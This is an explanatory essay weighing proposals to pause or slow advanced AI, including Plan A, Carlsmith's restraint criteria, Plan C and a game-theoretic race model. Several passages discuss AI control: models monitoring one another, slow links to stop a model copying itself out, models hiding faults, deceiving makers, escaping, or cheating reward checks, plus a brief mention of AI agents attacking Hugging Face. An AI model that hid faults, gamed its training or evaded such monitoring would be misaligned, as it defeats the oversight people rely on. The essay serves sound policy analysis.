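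Plan A, the deal the project recommends, appeared in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the project's scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explains why he thinks a few months would not be enough. One reason is that a misaligned model may hide its faults. New training methods can also introduce new faults, and developers may have to stop and restart several times before they reach superintelligence. Safe methods may also take longer to run. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each as capable as a person and thinking a hundred times as fast, could finish in a few years.

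Plan A is meant to reach that point safely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would first locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. From the early 2030s they would let AI become more capable, up to a shared limit that they would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and have huge numbers of AIs at that level work on alignment.

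People could not yet trust these systems, so they would rely on *control*, which means preventing a system from doing serious harm even if it tries to. The data centres would have connections so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out. Models from rival companies and countries would monitor one another and report suspicious behaviour to people. Scott Alexander, who wrote the summary, accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops short of building one. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue.

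The plan also tries to address overhang. If the deal breaks down, Kokotajlo wants the countries to destroy the data centres they have built since it began, so that a new race would be no faster than the old one.

Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer than a decade or two. Arms agreements often collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did when the United States withdrew after about two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might build a decisive system in somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and methods could eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous model, and nobody could reliably detect the training.

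MIRI would halt development before anyone built an AI able to take over AI research, while Plan A depends on such systems to solve alignment. The AI Futures Project calls the longer halt Plan S, and one of its authors concedes that it might be better than Plan A. Michael Dickens also prefers stopping early, and argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026) that a pause would only get harder to arrange. One likely reason is that human-level AI systems would make a great deal of money, and their owners would be close to building something even more valuable.

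Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo and his coauthors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith takes a more moderate view. He thinks safe development depends on three factors:

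- *Safety progress* is people's ability to develop more capable AI safely.
- *Risk evaluation* is their ability to judge how dangerous the next step would be.
- *Capability restraint* is their ability to steer or stop development when safety requires it.

The factors depend on one another. People who can stop but can't evaluate risk may stop too late or never restart. Evaluating risk lets them see danger coming, but they can't avoid it unless they can also stop.

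Carlsmith expects several years of restraint to be worthwhile under ideal conditions, where everyone stops and can restart sensibly. He estimates that waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. He thinks this should be easy to achieve for years, though perhaps not for decades.

His conditions rule out an unconditional halt as the final goal. He wants alignment research on real AI systems to continue, including research done by AIs, and he wants a procedure for approving the next step once it is safe enough. Developers would have to pass it again at every new level of capability, because a method that works at one level may fail at the next. The standard should also depend on circumstances. For example, if an illegal project is catching up, it may be right to let a careful one proceed with less evidence than usual.

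Carlsmith also thinks that a deal between rivals is less hopeless than people often assume. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, mocked people who hope to build a machine that remakes the world but consider it delusional to hope for coordination. In Carlsmith's example, a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is racing, it makes sense for the country to race too. But if both go slowly and the risk falls to 10%, the country has a strong reason to keep the truce, because breaking it would add 40 percentage points to its own risk of extinction. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by cheating even when the other cooperates. However, a government that puts its own risk at 2% has much less reason to keep the truce, and one that thinks its rival is cheating will want to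 cheat as well.

He doubts that restraint would last decades, mainly because training methods keep improving. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow research on training methods, but governments can find a data centre much more easily than a new method.

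Approving new systems could also expose secrets, because inspectors judging whether an American model is safe might have to see how it works, and some might pass what they learn to China. If the two countries agree to share everything, the leader gives up its advantage and illegal projects may learn from leaks. If they put all the work into one project, whoever runs it gains enormous power. Carlsmith also accepts that restraint may help authoritarian countries catch up, prolong exposure to other dangers and provoke a political backlash. He still favours serious work towards restraint, but disagrees with advocates who would give up technical alignment research to campaign for a ban.

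### If nobody ever solves alignment

A long delay would have some value even if alignment research failed completely. If launching advanced AI were certain to be fatal, people alive today would at least gain extra years of ordinary life.

People would also keep the AI systems they have. Kokotajlo's team thinks that AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would still change the world as much as the internet did, over 20 years, because businesses and researchers have barely begun to use it. Specialised systems could add to the benefits. Carlsmith mentions a proposal to build powerful tools instead of systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. He suspects this would sacrifice more than its supporters hope, but even a fraction of the benefits would make a long halt easier to bear.

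Time might also let researchers discover that the problem has no solution. In a race, they could learn this only from a catastrophe, but during a halt they could try many methods on weaker systems and look for a common reason why the methods fail. Mathematicians tried for some two thousand years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass, before Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it was impossible. Alignment research may never produce so clear a result. A long record of failure would persuade some people to give up and others to try something new, so a government that wanted a permanent ban might still have to defend it without proof that alignment is impossible.

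By then, however, there would be better means of maintaining a delay. Inspectors would know where the chips were and how people tried to hide them, and companies would have built their businesses around other technology. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* finds that societies have delayed or forgone a surprisingly varied range of technologies, including strategically promising ones that had once seemed inevitable. We probably underestimate how often this happens, because technologies that nobody deployed are hard to study. The essay doesn't claim that restraint would be easy or wise for AGI, and few of those technologies offered the prospect of as much power.

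Carlsmith doesn't think a permanent ban is a real option, because he believes that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake and that restraint will in practice be too imperfect to last forever. If he is right that restraint won't last, delaying without ever solving alignment could help people alive today but could not save their descendants.

### Could control be impossible?

There is a mathematical argument that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence. If we had a perfect checker that could tell whether any program will ever do something harmful, we could use it to find out whether any harmless program P ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs P and does the harmful thing as soon as P finishes. The new program does harm only if P finishes, so checking it would tell us whether P ever does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer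 that question for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

This proves less than it may seem to, because engineers need only one system that they can prove safe, not a way to judge every possible program. They can design that system to make the proof possible. In Alexander's best case for Plan A, researchers replace today's models with more mathematical systems for this reason.

Even then, somebody has to specify what the proof should show. That means defining harm to people precisely enough for a machine, in a world that the machine will transform, and nobody knows how to do this. People could instead approve the system's plans one at a time, but this gives little protection if they can't follow the reasoning behind them.

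Control also has to last. If it has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails within a century is 63%, and over a long enough time failure is almost certain. The argument is weaker if the yearly risk falls. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance that control ever fails is only about 13%, and an initially aligned system might help people lower the risk. Together, these arguments give good reason to think permanent control is extremely difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible.

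If alignment were impossible, a condition such as "no superintelligence until it is safe" would amount to a permanent ban. Some safety work could even do harm. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider the possibility that AI systems are bound to fail eventually. Safety measures that postpone the failure may then let the systems become more powerful first, so that the failure does more damage. This would be a reason to avoid Plan A's last step, where people hand over power to systems they have come to trust, but not a reason to oppose a halt, which delays failure by keeping powerful systems from being built.

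### The fear of a permanent pause

Critics worry that a pause would continue even after alignment was solved. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett divides past moratoriums into those that ended quickly, such as the voluntary 1974 halt to some genetic engineering experiments, and those that governments turned into indefinite bans. He thinks an indefinite AI pause is fairly plausible and would probably do more harm than good.

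For Yudkowsky and Soares, a pause that lasts as long as alignment is unsolved is working as intended. The objection that it might never end has more force when nobody could meet the condition for ending it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". A determined minority might prevent both indefinitely. Carlsmith warns against demanding formal proof or near-total agreement, because other dangers continue while people wait. His approval procedure would be a better safeguard than a fixed end date, which could arrive before the research was finished.

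A later generation can repeal a ban but can't recall a misaligned superintelligence. This is a good reason to prefer the risk of waiting too long, though it doesn't help the people who die in the meantime. The worry that a pause would become permanent is also hard to reconcile with another common objection, that any pause would soon collapse because countries would cheat and methods would spread. They could both be partly true if a ban permanently stopped open, careful developers while secret ones continued. But strong pressure to break a pause makes it less likely to last forever by accident.

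### The powers needed to enforce a ban

*AI pause will likely backfire* warns that a global moratorium would need a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty could help authoritarians, but consider the present course more dangerous in this respect too. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify what they were doing, so there would be no single world regulator. This removes one obvious route to tyranny, although two governments that control nearly all the world's AI chips would still have enormous power over everyone else.

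The powers needed to enforce a delay would probably grow with time. If the computing power needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, then after about four and a half years a training run of 10²² operations could achieve what now takes 10²⁴. Runs just under 10²², which MIRI's treaty would leave unrestricted, would then be almost as dangerous as the smallest runs it would prohibit today. Members would have to lower the thresholds repeatedly, and inspectors who began with giant data centres would end up searching ordinary laboratories. Members could avoid this only by stopping the research that makes training more efficient. Carlsmith finds the monitoring of chips somewhat frightening, and he finds the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving AI methods much more frightening.

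Racing to build superintelligence also carries a risk of tyranny. Kokotajlo points out that a president can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, whereas a superintelligence would be extremely useful for winning domestic political struggles. A government or company that built one and aligned it to itself might be able to rule everyone else without any treaty. The powers needed to enforce a pause therefore seem the smaller threat if the pause lasts a few years and inspectors mainly watch large data centres. The comparison is much less clear for a ban that lasts generations and has to police research as well as chips.

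## The case for safety-minded developers building advanced AI first

Halting AI development until researchers solve alignment would require a deal between governments, and even Plan A's designers give such a deal only a 5–20% chance. Without one, several companies and countries will probably keep building more capable systems. People who fear those systems can refuse to work on them, or can help build them and try to improve the outcome. Dario Amodei and his co-founders chose to build them when they started Anthropic. Scott Alexander, who writes about AI but doesn't build it, thinks people who share these fears should not press companies like Anthropic to stop while others continue.

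Amodei mainly expects a careful company to change how the rest of the industry behaves, which it could do even if it is never first. Alexander, by contrast, wants careful companies to be ahead when AI becomes dangerous, so they can use their lead to make one system safe.

### Why a worried company would build AI

In his September essay, Amodei says that refusing to build advanced AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast is reckless. This assumes that somebody will build the technology whatever Anthropic does. That is very likely true, because OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would still be training models if Anthropic closed tomorrow. It is less obvious that somebody would build it if everyone who worries about AI refused to, because their joint refusal might persuade governments to act.

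Who builds AI matters only if the builder's choices affect the result. In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei argues that the odds of disaster depend on what developers do, and that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". He says people often picture AI development instead as a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

The claim that choices affect the risk is much easier to accept than the claim that good choices make it small. If careful work lowered the chance of catastrophe from 95% to 85%, choices would matter a great deal, but nobody should build advanced AI. The first claim could still justify a careful company taking part if nobody can stop the others, since 85% is better than 95%. But Amodei also opposes a general pause, and that position depends on good choices making the risk small.

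Frontier developers are also well placed to study the problem because they have the most capable models, the chips to run large experiments and the staff who trained the models. Amodei compares alignment research on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about systems that can. In a March 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety, Anthropic had similarly argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that researchers without such systems might be unable to make progress on them.

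This is a good reason for alignment researchers to want access to frontier models, but a weaker reason for them to build the models, because a law could require every developer to give outside researchers access. Amodei himself wants outside evaluators to have nearly the same access as employees. Until such a law exists, working for a developer is the surest way to get access, and a developer that cares about alignment will probably give its researchers more computing power than one that doesn't.

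### The Race to the Top

In what Amodei calls the *Race to the Top*, competitors copy a company's safety practices. When a company publishes a safety method, its competitors can use it. If responsible practices attract talented people, competitors have to match them or lose recruits. Detailed public reports on a model's risks also help governments decide what to ask of the whole industry. Anthropic's founders hoped this would make the total risk from AI lower than it would have been without their company. Amodei says he isn't arguing for a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

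Amodei gives an example from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own observation. Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they fit in.

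Better evidence comes from what happened after Anthropic promised in September to admit outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The White House then recommended similar steps to the whole industry. By mid-November OpenAI had evaluators whom Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded". But OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure people, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. It is therefore unclear how much of the change was due to Anthropic's example.

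A company can do more to raise other developers' safety standards if it leads, but Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field. To compare these effects with made-up numbers, suppose a careless developer's system has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful developer's has a 20% chance. If a careful company joins the race and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls from 40% to about 33%. If its example also leads the others to cut their own risk to 35%, the overall risk falls to 30%. With that much influence, the company would lower the risk by five points even if it had no chance of finishing first. But if the extra competition leaves everyone with less time and adds ten points to every developer's risk, the overall risk returns to 40%, the same as if the careful company had never joined.

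Amodei does not estimate either effect. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy on the whole, though he admits many mistakes. He says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

### What Anthropic has done alone

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic took three steps without waiting for its competitors:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts have continuing access to the company, much as employees do. They check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff.
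- **The 14-day wait** before a new model may help develop later ones.
- **The six-week delay in training its next flagship model.** No particular incident prompted the decision, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

The second and third steps would cause little delay. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that a 14-day wait, if developers kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. They estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though they suspect that their model slightly underestimates this delay. Lifland still thinks the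 waiting period is useful practice. A company that has tried a short one will know more about how to run a longer one, and legislators can point to a working example.

### Another year or two

Amodei believes slowing down could achieve much more if the whole industry did it. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also spend it on *interpretability* (the study of what happens inside a model), more testing, and what he calls operational excellence. Researchers have plenty to study in today's models, unlike those of 2023.

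If "greatly" reducing the risk means at least halving it, safety research would have to remove 50% of the risk in a single year, or about 29% of the remaining risk each year for two years. At 10% a year, two years would remove only 19%. Amodei argues that researchers now have much better material, which is a reason to expect faster progress than in the past, but he doesn't estimate how fast. Lifland's estimate of many years implies much slower progress than Amodei's argument requires.

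The extra time would come partly from the lead that the United States and its allies hold over China. Amodei wants to protect and extend that lead by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants stronger defences against model theft and unauthorised *distillation*, in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of a better one. If these measures kept Chinese developers far enough behind, American companies could slow down together without China overtaking them. Meanwhile, he wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with China, as far as they could verify it.

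He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His three reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. A pause that China verifiably joined would largely remove the first reason. The benefits are a reason to keep a pause short, but they justify refusing one only if the risk is low or research is achieving little. His case therefore depends mostly on his belief that people can build AI safely.

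### How Plan C would work

Alexander is less attached to continued development than Amodei is. In his post *Against SURA*, Plan A covers every plan that works towards a global pause, including Plan S, and Plan C covers everything else. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander doubts Plan A will happen, so he thinks a large share of humanity's chances depends on carrying out Plan C well.

Under Plan C, the careful companies widen their lead, pause together, use the lead to work on alignment, and release the result "at the last possible moment" (Alexander's phrase, quoted by Buterin). In Mowshowitz's description, they would combine existing methods, none of which would be enough alone, to keep their AI trustworthy until it could do most of the alignment research itself.

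This reliance on AI researchers is why Alexander can hope months will be enough. If these researchers made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of work. But training runs take time, and people have to check the results. If a quarter of the work could not go any faster, six months would equal only about a year and a half.

Alexander is also fairly optimistic about the models that developers would start from. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks a model inherits something like virtue by learning to imitate human writing. Later training can corrupt this, especially if it rewards the model whenever a program accepts its answer, because the model may learn to cheat. If that is right, the companies mainly need to preserve their models' existing decent motives, which should be easier than creating them. Mowshowitz strongly disagrees with this view of alignment,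 though he accepts that handing the research over to AI could work.

#### What the 90% means

In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, Alexander said that a "really good Plan C+" would have a better than 90% chance of working. He started from his estimate of a 25% overall chance that AI leads to catastrophe. He guessed that the risk would be a little under half as large with a really good Plan C+, because that would be a much better situation than he expects.

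The 90% applies only if careful companies have already got well ahead and carried out the plan well. Alexander doesn't expect events to go that well, so the figure isn't an estimate of how likely Plan C is to save us. He reached it by adjusting his general view of AI risk, not by estimating each step, so anyone who begins with a higher overall risk will end with a higher risk for Plan C+. By the same method, someone who begins at 80% would give it a little over 60%.

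Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander's number is based on the assumption that alignment can usually be solved in roughly that time, so it can't be used to rebut Habryka's objection.

### Why Alexander opposes stopping alone

Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition of SURA, which has three parts. Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their employer is better than its competitors. Countries that take alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if others carry on. Mowshowitz objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

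In that case, SURA would remove the people that Plan C depends on. If an alignment researcher leaves Anthropic, the company may replace them with someone who cares less. If Anthropic itself stops, the companies still racing will be less careful on average. Mowshowitz agrees that if everyone followed SURA, it would damage Plan C, but he thinks a few more resignations could help or hurt.

Stopping alone might still be worthwhile if it made a global pause more likely, but how much more likely it would have to be depends on how dangerous Plan C is. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk under Plan A. If Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and the risk under Plan C is 25%, the total risk is 24%. A wave of resignations and shutdowns might double the chance of Plan A to 20% but make Plan C more dangerous. The total risk would then rise if Plan C's risk exceeded about 26%, so even a small increase in that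 risk from losing careful developers would outweigh the doubled chance of a global pause.

By the same calculation, someone who thinks Plan C is 90% likely to end in catastrophe should favor doubling the chance of Plan A, even if the risk under Plan C rises to 99%. Alexander and his critics therefore disagree largely about how likely alignment is to succeed. They could agree about how companies and governments respond to pressure and still recommend opposite strategies.

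Alexander also believes that SURA would make Plan A less likely. If he is right, SURA would have no benefit to offset the damage. Mowshowitz thinks it would make Plan A more likely. People who resign and explain why attract attention, but they lose whatever influence they had inside the company. A government negotiating a pause may also listen more to a leading developer than to one that has dropped out.

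As a middle course, a company could agree to stop only if others do too. According to Irving, Alexander thinks that a company would always agree to this more easily than to stopping outright. The idea is appealing because a conditional promise doesn't require the company to stop if nobody else makes one. Irving replies that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others were doing, and that companies are bad at this.

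### Alexander's reply to Buterin

Buterin argued that Plan C is in practice the same as the openly aggressive view that America should win the race. In both cases, people reason that they are the good guys and so should build powerful AI first. In the part of his reply that Pace quotes, Alexander accepts that the careful companies may fail to agree on a pause among themselves. But if people try hard for a fair bargain and fail, he doesn't think they should then press the better side to surrender.

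He offers four comparisons:

- He thinks both main American parties are badly flawed, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask them to drop out of a race that Republicans would then win.
- He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert.
- He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons by treaty, but not one country to do it while its enemies keep theirs.
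- He thinks Twitter is terrible, but he doesn't ask honest people to leave it to the dishonest ones.

In each case, if the better side withdraws, the worse side gains an advantage. The comparisons explain well why a person can hate a contest and still want one side to stay in it, but they are less helpful for deciding whether AI is that kind of contest. If Ukraine wins its war, Ukrainians are safe from the invader, but if a careful company wins the race with a misaligned system, everyone loses, including the company. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because using them could destroy both sides. But a country can deter its enemies with weapons it never uses, while Plan C ends with the release of the system. Alexander concedes that none of the comparisons is perfect. They are convincing to readers who already think a careful company has a good chance of building an aligned system. Readers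 who don't think so will be more convinced by Pace's counter-examples, in which both sides are building something that kills everyone.

### What it takes to spend a lead

For Plan C to work, the careful companies need a lead. They must also recognise when to stop, then stop, and align their system before their rivals catch up.

Alexander argues that people should protect whatever lead the careful companies have, but this doesn't show that their lead is large enough to let them pause. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that in mid-November 2026, OpenAI's newest Astra model matched Anthropic's latest Fable model on one index of general capability and was only three points behind on another. If Anthropic paused alone with a rival that close, it would soon lose its lead. OpenAI would have to pause too, and what would matter then is how far ahead both companies were of the next developer. Amodei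 avoids part of this problem by asking the whole industry to slow down under common rules, but that requires the other companies or the government to agree.

It is hard to recognise the right moment to stop. A company that stops six months too soon may use up its whole lead on a system too weak to teach it much about the dangerous one. If it waits too long, the system may already be able to deceive its makers or escape, which may be fatal. Amodei wants developers to assess the risks each time they begin training or internally using a new frontier model, and wants outsiders to check their work. Lifland supports both measures but warns that the science of risk assessment is still so poor that people will inevitably disagree about particular cases. The companies would also have to judge how close their rivals were, and rivals have reasons to hide it. Plan C, as its critics describe it, assumes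 that the companies will correctly judge both when to stop and how close their rivals are.

If people cannot build AI safely, safety-minded developers have to stop. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe this. But a company could believe for years that safe AI is possible in principle without knowing how to make its next model safe, and could release a system it didn't understand. The promise also leaves the decision to Anthropic's own judgement, with no standard for what evidence would be enough. In a 2023 statement, Anthropic warned that signs of a very hard alignment problem might be sudden and difficult to spot, and that it should assume it might be facing one until it had good evidence otherwise.

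The training delay shows that Anthropic will make some sacrifice for safety. It came eleven days after the company's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion and brought in many new shareholders whom a delay might disappoint. But delaying one stage of training by six weeks is a much smaller step than halting all frontier work while a competitor is a few weeks behind. Alexander argues that companies convinced of the danger are the most likely to stop, though he accepts that they may not. His argument requires only that they be more likely to stop than other companies, but Plan C works only if they are also likely enough to stop.

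Both men give reasons to expect the companies could align a system in time. Amodei points to how much researchers can learn from current models, and Alexander to the decency he thinks models already have and the help AI can give with research. Neither has shown that the work would fit into a lead of a few months. A fixed deadline also makes mistakes more likely. As a rival approaches, the careful company has to choose between releasing a system it isn't sure about and letting a less careful company go first. If it thinks its own system has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 60% chance, it should release its system under Plan C.

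Even if the first system is released successfully, rivals will finish their own soon afterwards, and those may be misaligned. The first system must therefore protect people from the rival systems, persuade the rivals to use its methods, or prevent them from finishing. Amodei expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If defence is harder than attack, a lead of a few months will help much less, unless the leading developer is willing to use its system to stop everyone else. Doing so would give one company, or the government that controlled it, power over every other country, even if the system were perfectly aligned.

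## The case against safety-minded developers building it

Critics of Plan C, in which careful companies build advanced AI first, mostly accept that those companies mean well. They object that every new company adds a competitor, that investors and rivals push companies to move fast whatever the founders intended, and that all sides in a race believe in their own good intentions. Some also think nobody should build something that might kill everyone, even if others do.

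### How the safety-minded companies began

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, and a year later Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. Google bought the company in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public during their later lawsuit. They and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after a bitter dispute with its leaders and started Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and four months later he launched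 xAI.

Most of these founders distrusted a company already in the race, and each added another competitor. The newcomers also pushed their rivals to move faster. Google had built chatbots but had been slow to release them. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed out a rival and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Some of the people most worried about AI also helped make it more capable. Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper showing how predictably models improve with more data and computing power. That finding gave every developer a reason to spend more.

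Anthropic at first tried not to lead. It trained an early version of its model Claude in 2022 and held it back until the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong post of the company's 2023 statement, recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to be near the front, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the front, where it would speed up the race. By September 2026 its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, was arguing that "you can't do safety from second place" (quoted in the references of Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, 2026), and a company that believes this will find it very hard to fall behind on purpose.

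None of this proves that the race would have been slower without the safety-minded companies. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and chips were improving anyway, so somebody would probably have built large models before long. Suppose these companies together brought advanced AI forward by two years, and each lost year of research would have removed 10% of the remaining risk. They would then need to have lowered the risk by 19% in other ways to avoid increasing it overall. The lost years matter less if people were learning little from research on weaker models, as Amodei believes, and more if governments also needed the time.

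Anthropic probably did less to speed up the race than OpenAI, because Google and OpenAI were already competing when Anthropic began. But this defence gets stronger with every new company. OpenAI could say that Google would build AI anyway, Anthropic could say the same of Google and OpenAI, and the next founder can add Anthropic to the list. Each may be right that its own entry changes little, even if together they changed a great deal.

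### Racing to the precipice

An extra competitor can raise the risk even when every team wants to avoid disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) show this in *Racing to the Precipice* with a model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. It also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

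A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. At µ = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

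Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both begin at a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows how capable either team is. If one team cuts its safety to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth about 0.9, so the team gains 0.009. However, it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its system is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.005. Cutting safety is therefore worthwhile for each team, and both continue until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%. Neither team is more likely to win than if both had taken every precaution, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been in that case.

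For n teams in this position, safety settles at µ/(en), or at 1 if that is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At µ = 1 the chances of disaster are:

| Teams and enmity | Know no capabilities | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
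| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every column, and the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. When they know everyone's capability, the leader takes precautions only up to the point where the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. At e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, which resembles spending a lead under Plan C. With two teams the lead averages a third, so the risk averages two thirds. With five teams the lead averages only a sixth. A new company hoping to build a lead and spend it on safety therefore also makes large leads less likely.

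More teams can also be safer in one case, when skill matters much more than taking risks and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Information about rivals may do less harm than the table suggests. A later model, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, finds that teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. Corner-cutting is the greater worry in late 2026, with the leading American companies only weeks or a few points apart.

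How much a company reduces the risk by leaving the race depends heavily on how many other teams there are. If µ = 1, e = 1, and no team knows its own or the others' capabilities, the withdrawal of one of five teams lowers the risk only from 80% to 75%. Under the same conditions, the withdrawal of one of two teams lowers it from 50% to zero, because the remaining team has nobody to race.

#### What the model leaves out

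The model assumes that all teams are equally concerned about disaster and understand it equally well, so it omits the main reason for wanting a safety-minded developer in the race. We can add such a developer by assuming that one of the two teams in the first example takes every precaution whatever its rival does. The rival then does best with a safety level of about 0.82. It wins two thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 12%, compared with 50% when both teams cut corners. A careful team can therefore make a race much safer, but only if it stays careful while it is losing. It would do better for itself by cutting its precautions a little, and the same incentive starts the race that leads to a 50% chance of disaster.

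In the model, teams choose only once, so they can't build trust, watch one another or agree to slow down. They can't copy one another's safety methods, so there is no Race to the Top. No government sets a minimum safety standard. Precautions always slow a team down, although in practice a more reliable AI system may sell better. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in the model also hurts every team equally, whereas a real accident might ruin one company while its competitors survive.

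When a disaster would kill everyone, that last assumption is reasonable, and it makes restraint harder. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players keep racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. The clearest case is when the danger is the same whoever wins. A player who drops out faces the same chance of catastrophe and also loses the prize, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't change the choice. This reasoning applies to a company unless its own restraint changes what others do or its system would be safer than theirs.

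### What investors and rivals reward

The sincerity of a company's founders is little protection against competitive pressure. Suppose every company started out equally careful. A company that spent three months longer than its rivals testing each model would be a year behind after four models. As Rodriguez points out, a company that holds back loses customers, investors and the best researchers to its rivals. It then has less money for the next model. After a few years, the companies left at the frontier would mostly be those that hadn't waited, even if nobody there had become greedier or more reckless.

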